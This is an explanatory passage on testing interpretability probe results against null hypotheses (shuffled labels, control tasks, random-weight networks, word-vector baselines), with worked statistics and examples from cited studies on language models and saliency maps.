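# Testing interpretability findings against the statistics of the training data

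## What a probe result claims and what a null hypothesis asks of it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Many of its findings concern language models, the networks behind chatbots, and take the form "the model represents X", where X may be a place, a date, an emotion or the truth of a sentence. For example, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) passed the names of cities and other places through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded the numbers that the models computed internally. They used some of the places to fit a linear formula that predicts latitude and longitude from those numbers, and the formula then predicted the coordinates of the other places.

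A probe result like this could mean that the model, while learning to predict text, has built something like a map of the world, with Lyon near Geneva and far from Lima. It could also mean that the model has recorded which words turn up together. Texts about Lyon and Geneva share more vocabulary with each other (a language, a river, the names of neighbouring towns) than with texts about Lima, and a formula could turn those overlaps into rough coordinates without a map. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, argues that findings of this kind need testing against the second explanation, and traces the idea behind it to the linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps".

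The readings are partly compatible. If word co-occurrence tracks geography closely enough, a network that has recorded co-occurrence has also recorded some geography, and whether that counts as a map depends partly on what one wants a map to do. An experiment can settle the narrower question of how much of the finding would have arisen from word co-occurrence alone.

### From training text to a probe's score

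A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in its training text, which for Llama-2 ran to about two trillion tokens. Given the start of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Nobody gives the network a table of coordinates, so anything it learns about Lyon comes from sentences that mention Lyon or places like it.

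When the trained model processes a text, it first looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer then updates that vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, so "Paris" can have a different vector after a sentence about Texas than after one about France. The vector at a given layer is called the activation. It has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest.

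A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. For latitude it multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

predicted latitude = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

The researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit places whose latitude is known, without changing the language model. Researchers prefer linear probes because a very flexible probe can compute the property itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such a probe may show only that the property can be computed from the activations, not that the activations encode it. Probing is older than today's language models. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) identifies two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, as perhaps the first to use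 it. Both probed word vectors, which now serve as a baseline.

A linear probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers can generally fit the latitudes of 4,000 cities perfectly, even if the activations contain no geographic information. Researchers therefore train the probe on some items and score it only on the others. This is held-out testing, and a property is decodable if a probe predicts it on held-out items. But a probe can roughly locate a held-out French town just from its country, because the training set contains many other French towns. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves point out that if a model represented only which country each town is in, a probe could still place every town at the centre of its country.

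Two scores recur in this literature. For quantities such as latitude the usual one is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

R² is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect probe. It can be negative on held-out items, which means predicting the average would have done better. For yes-or-no properties, such as whether a sentence describes pain, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random item with the property than to a random item without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

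Co-occurrence is how often two words appear near each other in a body of text. A static word vector compresses a word's co-occurrences into a few hundred numbers, so that words that appear near similar words get similar vectors. Each word has only one vector, so in Barenholtz's example *sharp* has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". To represent a name or a sentence, one averages the vectors of its words, which discards their order. A probe can take these averages as input in place of activations, and since no network has processed the item, whatever the probe gets right comes from fixed word associations. A language model learns from far more text and handles words in context, so it may hold richer associations, which makes the word-vector score a lower bound on what association can achieve.

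### Four claims inside the word "represents"

Suppose a probe predicts longitude from layer 20 activations with a high R². The score directly supports only the conclusion that this probe can decode longitude from those activations. A low score would support even less, because the activations may contain longitude in a form that this probe cannot read.

A stronger claim is that the network computed the property rather than inheriting it from its input. The input embeddings may already carry a fair amount of geography, in which case a probe at layer 20 may be reading information that the earlier layers only passed along. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists four ways in which interpretability findings fail, one of which is claiming computation when the experiment measured only decodability. The other three are estimation error, an explanation that fits the network badly, and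 several incompatible explanations that fit it equally well. Information inherited from the embeddings is still learned, because the embedding table is trained along with the rest of the network.

Another claim is that the network represents more than word associations. The competing hypothesis, the co-occurrence null, is that a representation reflects only which words occur together in the training text. Most of the dispute over maps, calendars and emotions in language models is about this claim. It is the hardest of the four to define because "word associations" can mean anything from counts of neighbouring words to the subtlest regularities in a large body of text, and in that broadest sense a model trained only on text has nothing else to learn from. The claim becomes testable once a researcher specifies which associations the null includes.

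Whether the model uses the property is a separate matter again. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which a linguistic property took the same value in every example of a model's training data. Knowing the property could not have helped the model with its task, and yet a probe could learn to predict it from the activations. Testing for use means interfering with the network. In amnesic probing, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues review, the researcher takes the probe's weights as a direction w and subtracts from every activation h the part that lies along it:

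h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

If the model's output gets worse after researchers subtract the part of the activation along w, the information there probably mattered, although the subtraction may have damaged something else. If the output stays the same, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Researchers can also copy the part along w from one input's activation into another's and check whether the output changes to match. Barez and colleagues conclude that probes are best for generating hypotheses, which such interventions can test.

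These claims do not build on one another, so evidence that a model uses or computes the information a probe finds does not rule out the co-occurrence null. A model might rely heavily on a plain word association, and producing that association may also take real computation. For example, "Caspian Sea" enters the network as separate tokens, and some layer has to join them before the associations of the whole name become available.

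### The Monte Carlo test

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. We can't tell without something to compare it to. If 85 percent of the items have the same label, a "probe" that ignores the activations and always gives that label scores 85. A null hypothesis provides the comparison. It is the less interesting explanation that we must rule out before a result counts as a discovery.

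A well-known brain imaging study shows what can happen without a correction for the number of tests. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested 8,064 small volumes of the scan, one at a time, for a response to the photographs. Sixteen passed at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight should pass by chance, and none passed after the correction. For the journal version, they counted 260 comparable studies in the 2008 issues of *NeuroImage* and found that only 193 had made such a correction.

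*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a procedure based on the salmon example: running the whole analysis on a network known to lack the mechanism in question and checking whether it still returns a finding. Correcting for the number of tests is enough to deal with the salmon, but it doesn't help with the harder case in AI, where a result is far above chance but no higher than the same analysis reaches on a network with random weights. Interpretability researchers have complained about missing comparisons before. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) asked for explicit null hypotheses and pointed to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2018 that many saliency methods gave almost the same picture after all the network's weights were replaced with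 random numbers, or after the network was trained on shuffled labels. Six years after Leavitt and Morcos's paper, the survey by Barez and colleagues still lists missing baselines among the field's problems.

The test itself is short. Choose a statistic T that measures the finding, such as the probe's held-out R², and compute it for the real case. Then build B artificial cases in which the null is true by construction, for instance B copies of the network with random weights. Run exactly the same analysis on each and count how many reach a value at least as large as T. The p-value is

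p = (1 + number of null draws at least as large as T) / (B + 1)

Suppose the trained network scores 0.60 and the best of B = 20 null networks scores 0.52. No null network reaches 0.60, so p = 1/21, about 0.048, the smallest value that 20 draws can give. If one null network had scored 0.61, p would be 2/21, about 0.095, which is above the customary threshold of 0.05. With B = 100, the smallest value is 1/101, about 0.0099, and p stays under 0.05 even if four null networks match the trained one (5/101 is about 0.0495). *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics*, a paper from another field that relies on the same test, recommends choosing B so that 0.05 × (B + 1) is a whole number, as with 19, 99 or 999 draws. The false-alarm rate at that threshold is then exactly 5 percent.

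The added 1s keep the test from raising false alarms more often than its threshold allows. If the null is true, the real result is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 values, so it comes top with probability 1/(B + 1). Dividing the plain count by B would give that top result a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) derive the effect on the false-alarm rate in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. By their formula, a researcher who makes 20 draws, leaves out the 1s and rejects at 0.05 raises a false alarm 2 times in 21, almost twice the intended rate. The number of false alarms grows with the number of tests. In their example from genetics, with 1,000 draws for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero when no gene has any effect, and no later correction can remove them.

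The same arithmetic applies to probe studies, because a model has many layers and researchers usually try them all. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 32 layers that gives 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, and no layer can reach it with fewer than 639 null draws. Letting T be the score of the best layer, and picking the best layer afresh in every null draw, needs fewer draws because it turns 32 tests into one. Comparing the best layer of the real network with a fixed layer of the null networks is invalid, because picking the best layer would produce a gap by itself.

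### What each null removes

"The null" can refer to any of several hypotheses, and a finding may rule out one but not another. The table lists the five that matter here.

| Null | Holds fixed | Destroys | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (always give the average or the commonest label) | The labels | All information about the individual item | Decodable, in the weakest sense |
| Shuffled labels | The activations, the probe, the set of labels | The pairing of each item with its true label | Decodable, as against luck or memorising by the probe |
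| Random weights | The network's design, the input text, the true labels, the probe | What training put into some or all of the weights | Computed by the network |
| Word vectors | The items, the labels, the probe, fixed word associations from a large body of text | Word order, context and all processing by the network | Beyond word associations |
| Edited training data | The network's design, the training procedure, the rest of the text | One chosen pattern in the text, such as the co-occurrence of two groups of words | Beyond word associations |

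None of the five shows whether the model uses the property. Testing that requires intervening on the trained network, with separate controls such as removing a random direction instead of the probe's direction.

Randomising every weight also randomises the embeddings, so a trained network can beat the null merely by having good embeddings. To test what the layers computed, a researcher can keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the weights above them. Shuffling labels reuses activations that are already on disk. Editing the training data is the most informative of these comparisons, but it is also the rarest, probably mainly because it requires training a model again.

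The formula for p does not apply to every row. One can redraw shuffled labels and random weights any number of times, but a set of word vectors is a single fixed baseline. For that comparison, what matters is how large the gap in score is and whether it would hold up on a different sample of items. Barenholtz recomputes the gap on many resampled test sets, drawing whole countries or centuries instead of single items, because towns in one country resemble each other so much that treating them as independent would make the gap look more certain than it is.

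Rejecting a null hypothesis rules out only that hypothesis. If a probe does better than one trained on shuffled labels, the activations carry information about the property, but the result doesn't show where that information came from. If a probe does better on a language model's activations than on static word vectors, the model may have a map, or it may have better word associations than one fixed vector per word can hold.

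Failing to reject the null hypothesis proves even less. With ten null draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so even a flawless probe would miss the 0.05 threshold. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) object in *Go Figure* to brain imaging readers treating the null as confirmed when they assume that a region that misses the threshold has no effect. To argue for the null, a researcher has to say in advance how small a gap would be negligible, then show that the plausible range for the gap lies within that limit. Even a convincing tie between word vectors and a language model would show only that their scores are similar, and two quite different representations can earn the same score. Barenholtz finds that averaged word vectors fall well short of the language models on places and dates, but that static vectors learned for whole Wikipedia entries, each belonging to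 one identified place or person, match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death. Barenholtz concludes from these ties only that decodability cannot show that the models have a map, not that they lack one.

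## Shuffled labels and what a probe can learn by itself

A permutation test on a probe is a Monte Carlo test that uses shuffled labels as the null. For each null draw, the researcher shuffles the true labels across items, which preserves each label's frequency but removes its relationship to the activations, then trains a new probe on the shuffled labels and records its held-out score. Each draw must also repeat any search for the best layer or probe settings. One of the tests in *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) repeats its whole search in each of 1,000 permutations.

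*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a typical result of shuffling the labels. It probes thirteen language models for three "evidence states" in question answering from retrieved documents. The probes score between 0.69 and 0.91 with the true labels and average 0.332 with shuffled labels, about the one in three expected by chance. The shuffled score was to be expected, because when labels are random item by item, nothing a probe learns from the training items helps it on the others, however powerful it is. The test therefore only compares the real score with chance, and doesn't show how much of that score comes from what the probe learned by itself.

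This matters for language because words recur. If *the* is a determiner in the training sentences, a probe that merely recognises *the* can label it correctly in the test sentences too. A plain shuffle doesn't expose this kind of learning. It gives different occurrences of *the* different labels, so memorising the word no longer helps.

### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a made-up labelling on which memorising does pay off. Their control task gives each word type (the word itself, as opposed to its occurrences) a random label, which it keeps in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the words and memorising a label for each. The measure is then

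selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Take five words and two tags, with a coin flip to decide each control tag:

| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| river | noun | verb |
| dog | noun | noun |
| eat | verb | noun |
| sing | verb | verb |
| love | noun or verb, depending on the sentence | verb |

Suppose the test set contains each word twice, with *love* once as a noun and once as a verb, and the training set has the same proportions. A probe that can read only a noun-versus-verb direction in the activations gets all 10 real tags right. On the control task it can do no better than always answer "verb", which is right 6 times, so its selectivity is 40 points. A second probe recognises each word and looks up its usual tag. It gets 9 real tags right, missing one *love*, and all 10 control tags, so its selectivity is −10 points. The two probes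 score almost the same on the real task, and both would drop to about 5 out of 10 in a plain permutation test.

Hewitt and Liang ran the full-sized version on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word embeddings. The real task had 45 part-of-speech tags, and they drew the control tags with roughly the same frequencies. These are the percentages for probes on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
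|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real tags, the linear probe and the first of the multilayer probes are 0.1 points apart in accuracy, but their selectivities differ by 21.5 points. Accuracy barely reflects this difference because most words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe can tag most words correctly by memorising them, and at 97 percent there is little left to gain. Narrowing the hidden layer to 10 units recovered much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not help.

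The larger probe also often tagged singular names ending in *-s*, like *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.*, as plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that this probe was itself combining "looks plural" with "is a name", and that the linear probe was less able to do so.

Some later work uses the word selectivity more loosely. *ChronoLens* (2026), for example, subtracts the accuracy of a probe trained on simply shuffled labels. The resulting score is roughly the margin over guessing, and it still includes any accuracy the probe gains by memorising words.

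### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can have learned the control labels, because the labels are random and the network never saw them. But the probe still has to recognise the words, which is easier from some activations than from others. In their results, probes on ELMo's second layer have slightly lower accuracy than probes on the first (96.6 against 97.2) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest this may just be because word identity is harder to read from the second layer.

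*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested whether control accuracy measures the probe alone by running the control task on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights. If it did, accuracy would be the same on both. On the random copy, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a multilayer probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear one. The paper's own method uses no separate probe and instead trains a prefix of artificial tokens that steers GPT-2 into giving the tag as its next token. With this method, control accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%, about one point better than always giving the most common tag.

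Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained GPT-2 (19.8, against 40.8 for the linear probe). But it also learns the least from a random network, where it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, even on the real task. The random-network result seems the better guide to what a method can learn without help from the model, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that random weights may stop a prefix from working.

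A low selectivity is therefore hard to interpret. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) follows two Pythia language models through training and probes them for properties including the distance between each word and the word it grammatically depends on. Selectivity for this distance is negative at every stage. The distance depends mostly on the sentence, whereas the control labels depend only on the word, whose identity is very easy for a probe to read. But selectivity rises steadily during training, so the models do seem to be acquiring something, and a negative value is not evidence that the property is absent.

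### Information and effort

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of preferring selective probes. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, the amount that an activation R reveals about a tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss (the negative log of the probability it gives the right tag) is never lower than H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate, whatever its size. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it. Pimentel and colleagues also see nothing wrong with a probe memorising words, since knowing a language includes knowing a lot of words. They add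 that a control task looks little like language, because *love* always has the same tag and a lookup table is the ideal solution.

The argument also implies that a perfect probe would measure a fact about English and nothing about the network. Two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so in principle one can recover the sentence from its activations, and they contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and say that the field needs a measure of how easily a probe can extract the information. Selectivity is a crude attempt at such a measure, so their critique applies more to how control tasks measure ease of extraction than to the goal of measuring it.

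In place of control tasks they propose control functions. A control function c deliberately throws away part of the activation, and the gain is what the discarded part was worth:

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Their main control function replaces each activation with the word's static fastText vector, which keeps the word but discards the sentence. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty is 3.61 bits. FastText reduces it to 0.39 bits and the language model BERT to 0.23, so BERT's gain over fastText is 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the initial uncertainty. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages they tried. In Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, because discarding information cannot add any, and the negative estimate comes from training the probes on limited data. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more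 on the sentence, the gain was positive in all eleven languages but never above about 12 percent. This control function is in effect a word-vector baseline, so unlike a shuffle it directly tests the role of word association.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure the effort. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first small block without any help, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and carry on:

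L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one. With 45 tags, an uncompressed label takes about 5.5 bits. Once the probe gives the right tag a probability of 0.9, a label takes only 0.15 bits. The probe can learn a simple regularity from a few examples, after which nearly all labels need few bits, whereas random labels need many bits until the probe has been trained on each word.

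On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5 percent on the real tags and 91.9 percent on the control tags. That difference looks small, but the code for the real tags took 96 kilobits and the code for the control tags took 515. On the word embeddings, accuracy was higher for the control tags (96.3 percent against 93.7), though their code was still much longer (302 kilobits against 173). Voita and Titov call that accuracy ranking wrong, which seems a little harsh, because a control tag depends only on the word and an embedding identifies the word, so the control tags really are more predictable from embeddings. They also take more effort to learn, and only the code length reflects this. Code length was also more stable. Across ten probe designs on the embeddings, accuracy was higher for the control task in eight, but its code was never shorter than the real task's.

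### Shuffles that almost anything can beat

Shuffling should break only the link between labels and activations. But if a property varies smoothly or comes in clusters, shuffling destroys that structure too. Towns in France, for example, have similar latitudes, and shuffling latitudes among towns worldwide removes that similarity. A probe trained on activations that reveal only which country a town is in will therefore score much higher on the real latitudes than on any shuffled set.

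In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) found an extreme case outside language. They studied small networks that solve physics equations by taking a position and a time and returning, for example, the temperature there. They tested whether the activations tracked concepts such as the steepness of the true solution, comparing each concept with a version whose values were shuffled across the points of a grid. Every concept passed by more than five standard deviations. Shuffled values jump from one point to the next, so no smooth function can follow them. But a network with random weights also computes smooth functions of position and time, and many of these correlate with the true concept.

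They therefore used other networks as the null. For each equation, they ran the same analysis on 5 untrained networks and 15 trained on different equations, and a concept passed only if the real network scored above the 95th percentile of these. Of 25 concepts, 16 passed with a linear probe on the whole layer, and 13 passed with the best single feature of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. In the network for the Burgers equation, whose solution develops a sharp front, a probe recovered the steepness with an R² of 0.85, against 0.43 for the null. For the heat equation, whose solution is a smooth bump, probes reached an R² near 1 on every network, trained or not. Although the heat network had solved its equation to within 0.1 percent, the concept was too easy to recover for the test to reveal anything about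 training.

### Shuffling within groups

Unrelated networks are not always available, but a better shuffle is often enough. The researcher decides which structure is uninteresting and shuffles only in ways that preserve it. To remove the effect of word identity from the five-word example, one would swap tags only among occurrences of the same word. *River* and *dog* would stay nouns, and only the tags of *love* would move. The lookup probe would then score about 9 out of 10 on both real and shuffled tags, so it would correctly fail the test. Only words that can take more than one tag count in this test, so it needs plenty of them.

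In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had a language model reason step by step and copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once. They labelled each activation by whether the second run answered correctly and trained a probe to predict the label. The second run was correct more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning each activation came from. They therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but randomises which questions are labelled as answered correctly.

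Averaged over 25 tasks at layer 29 of LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probe had an AUC of 0.836 and the shuffled one 0.552. Position alone therefore raises the AUC about 0.05 above chance, and the real probe scores 0.284 higher still. A control task in Hewitt and Liang's style, with one random label per position, reached 0.615. The averages for a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, were similar, but on one of its tasks, which asks for judgements about causes, the real probe scored only 0.524 and beat the shuffled one by 0.042. Even where the gap is large, the probe may just be recognising kinds of question for which the copying tends to work at any position.

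Other kinds of structure in the data call for other restrictions on the shuffle. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's output weights sort words into categories such as animals. They shuffled the categories only among tokens matched on properties like frequency and length. When neighbouring labels in a sequence depend on each other, researchers can move whole label sequences intact, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) does for networks trained on tasks such as matching brackets. Its probes reach an accuracy of 1.00 with the real labels but stay at about 0.24 with shuffled ones, which is the accuracy that position alone allows. But a restricted shuffle controls only for the structure that the researcher thought to preserve. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) makes this point about its own result on brain recordings,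 where a probe scored 0.793 against 0.502 for labels shuffled within each person.

### Word associations beat the shuffle too

Shuffling the latitudes of cities removes the relationship between Lyon's latitude and its activation, but also the relationship between Lyon's latitude and the words that surround *Lyon* in the training text. A probe that used only those words would therefore also do better on the true latitudes than on shuffled ones, so a finding that passes the test may still reflect only word association.

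Control tasks have the same limitation. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) predicted parts of speech from sparse autoencoder features of LLaMA-3-8B with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.54 when each word was given a fixed random tag. They conclude that word identity plays a minor role, but a probe on the model's input embeddings, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, also scored 0.88. *River* and *dog* probably have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, and a probe can use that similarity to predict real tags but not random ones.

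A restricted shuffle could in principle deal with this by swapping labels only among items that have the same word associations, but hardly any two cities do, so there would be almost no labels to swap.

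## Random-weight networks and what is readable before training

A researcher can run the whole analysis on a network with random weights, keeping the true labels instead of shuffling them. A probe on such a network often scores far better than chance, because random layers transform their input without erasing the information in it.

### How the input survives random layers

Take a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix M of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/m, where m is the number of outputs. For two input vectors x and y at a distance ‖x − y‖, each output differs by a random amount with variance ‖x − y‖²/m. Adding up the squared differences over all m outputs gives, on average,

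‖Mx − My‖² = ‖x − y‖²

The typical error is √(2/m) times this, or about 5 percent for m = 768, the number of values in an activation of the standard BERT model. Random weights preserve which inputs are close together and which are far apart.

Real layers also apply a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, prove that such a layer still roughly preserves distances, and that its input can be reconstructed from its output with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. Their proof doesn't cover transformers such as BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. But each transformer block adds its output to its input, so the embedding also reaches later blocks directly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a transformer with random weights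 almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if one ignores rounding.

A probe on a random language model can therefore often identify the input word. If the embeddings are random too, *river* and *dog* have unrelated vectors, but *river* has the same vector every time it enters the network, and a probe can learn to label that vector a noun. It can't label a word that is missing from its training set, because random embeddings don't place similar words near each other. So the random baseline should be highest for properties that depend mostly on the word, in data where the same words recur often.

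How much can be read from a random-weight network depends on the network. In the random-weight copy of GPT-2 that Li and colleagues probed, word identity was harder to read than in the trained model, perhaps because random attention blends each word with the words before it.

### Untrained encoders

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured the baseline for LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. They probed for parts of speech and for supertags, a much finer set of 1,327 grammatical labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. They also varied how many of the labelled sentences the probe could train on. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the first layer above the embeddings:

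| Property and share of labelled data | Always the word's commonest tag | Untrained network | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, training the network raises part-of-speech accuracy by only 3 points. With 1 percent of the data, the gain is 20 points, and a probe on the untrained network does worse than assigning each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from an activation, and these probes did better on the untrained networks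 than on any trained one. Training apparently discards some information about nearby words and puts grammatical categories into a form that a probe can learn from few examples.

The amount of probe data can even reverse the result. One of their networks, an autoencoder trained only to reproduce its input sentence, scored lower than the untrained network on parts of speech when the probe had all the data (92.1 against 93.7), but higher when it had 1 percent (81.1 against 74.5). A comparison with a random network at a single sample size can therefore mislead in either direction, so it seems worth repeating at several sizes.

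### Which weights to randomise

A researcher can also randomise only some of the weights, or use a copy of the network saved early in training.

| Null network | What it keeps from training | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Nothing | Did training matter at all? |
| Trained embeddings, random blocks above | The embedding table | Did the blocks add to what the embeddings already hold? |
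| One block random | All the other blocks | Does the finding depend on this block? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | When in training did the finding appear? |

Randomising one block in the middle gives the blocks above it inputs unlike any they received in training. If a probe near the top then fails, the cause may be this mismatch rather than the loss of anything specific to the randomised block. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations as a null. A rotation can test claims about individual neurons because it mixes them, but it can't test an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match.

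### Saliency maps

Randomising a network step by step became well known through work on images. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used it to test saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Starting at the output, they replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, block by block, until no trained weights were left. At each step they compared the new saliency map with the original. They also randomised single layers while keeping the trained weights in the rest, with similar results.

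The plain gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, gave a different map once the weights were random, as did GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, gave almost the same map throughout, as did its combination with GradCAM. With methods that multiply the gradient by the image, the bird in the photograph was still visible after many blocks had become random, although the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original map. Adebayo and colleagues found that multiplying an image by random numbers also leaves its structure visible, so the bird in the maps came from the photograph.

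The other test used networks trained on shuffled labels. Unlike shuffling the labels for a probe, this makes the network itself learn the wrong labels. Training continued until the network had memorised more than 95 percent of them, and it could still only guess on new images. Such a network has trained weights but has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels. The gradient maps changed substantially, while Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit as relevant. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures.

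*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task. It used constructed images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed. The objection seems right, though limited. In a photograph of one bird, the bird's outline is a plausible explanation for almost any network, so the trained and random maps may agree partly because there is little else to highlight. Such single-object tasks have the same weakness as the heat equation in Patil and colleagues' study, where every network passed. Researchers still use the original check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

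### Three probes against a hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which random networks yield plausible findings. For example, sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random transformers. The paper then runs the Monte Carlo test on three probing results, with 100 random networks for each.

The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews. At each layer of BERT, a linear probe predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative from its average activation. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the 100 random reinitialisations, though the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. An average of random word vectors still carries information about which words a sentence contains, and a word like *dreadful*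 or *superb* is often enough to identify the sentiment.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. With a tenth of the sentences held out at a time, each probe had 900 training sentences for 769 parameters, so its held-out score may be a poor guide to how a probe trained on more sentences would do. The trained network also wouldn't necessarily gain more from extra sentences, since the untrained one gained more in Zhang and Bowman's experiments.

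For parts of speech, the experiment used 500 sentences of news text and one probe per layer. The trained model looked strong against a baseline that always gives the most common tag, but its advantage over the random networks was much smaller, and only the middle layers stood out. With only 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, which is larger than the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/12 for BERT's twelve layers, so no layer could have passed. Comparing the trained model's best layer with each random network's best layer would have avoided this, because it requires only one test.

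The paper warns against reading this as evidence that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings and survives the random layers. The quantity of interest is how much the trained model adds, which can be zero even when the score is very high. The paper suggests that a property that can't be read linearly from the tokens would make a useful contrast.

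The third experiment used Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places and Pythia-160m, a small language model. A linear probe predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the activations averaged over the tokens of its name. Here the null networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the blocks above them were random.

The raw embeddings already gave an R² of about 0.45. After the random blocks it was about 0.38. The trained blocks slightly improved on the random ones, and by the final layers the trained model was ahead with a Z of about 25, where

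Z = (trained score − average null score) / standard deviation of the null scores

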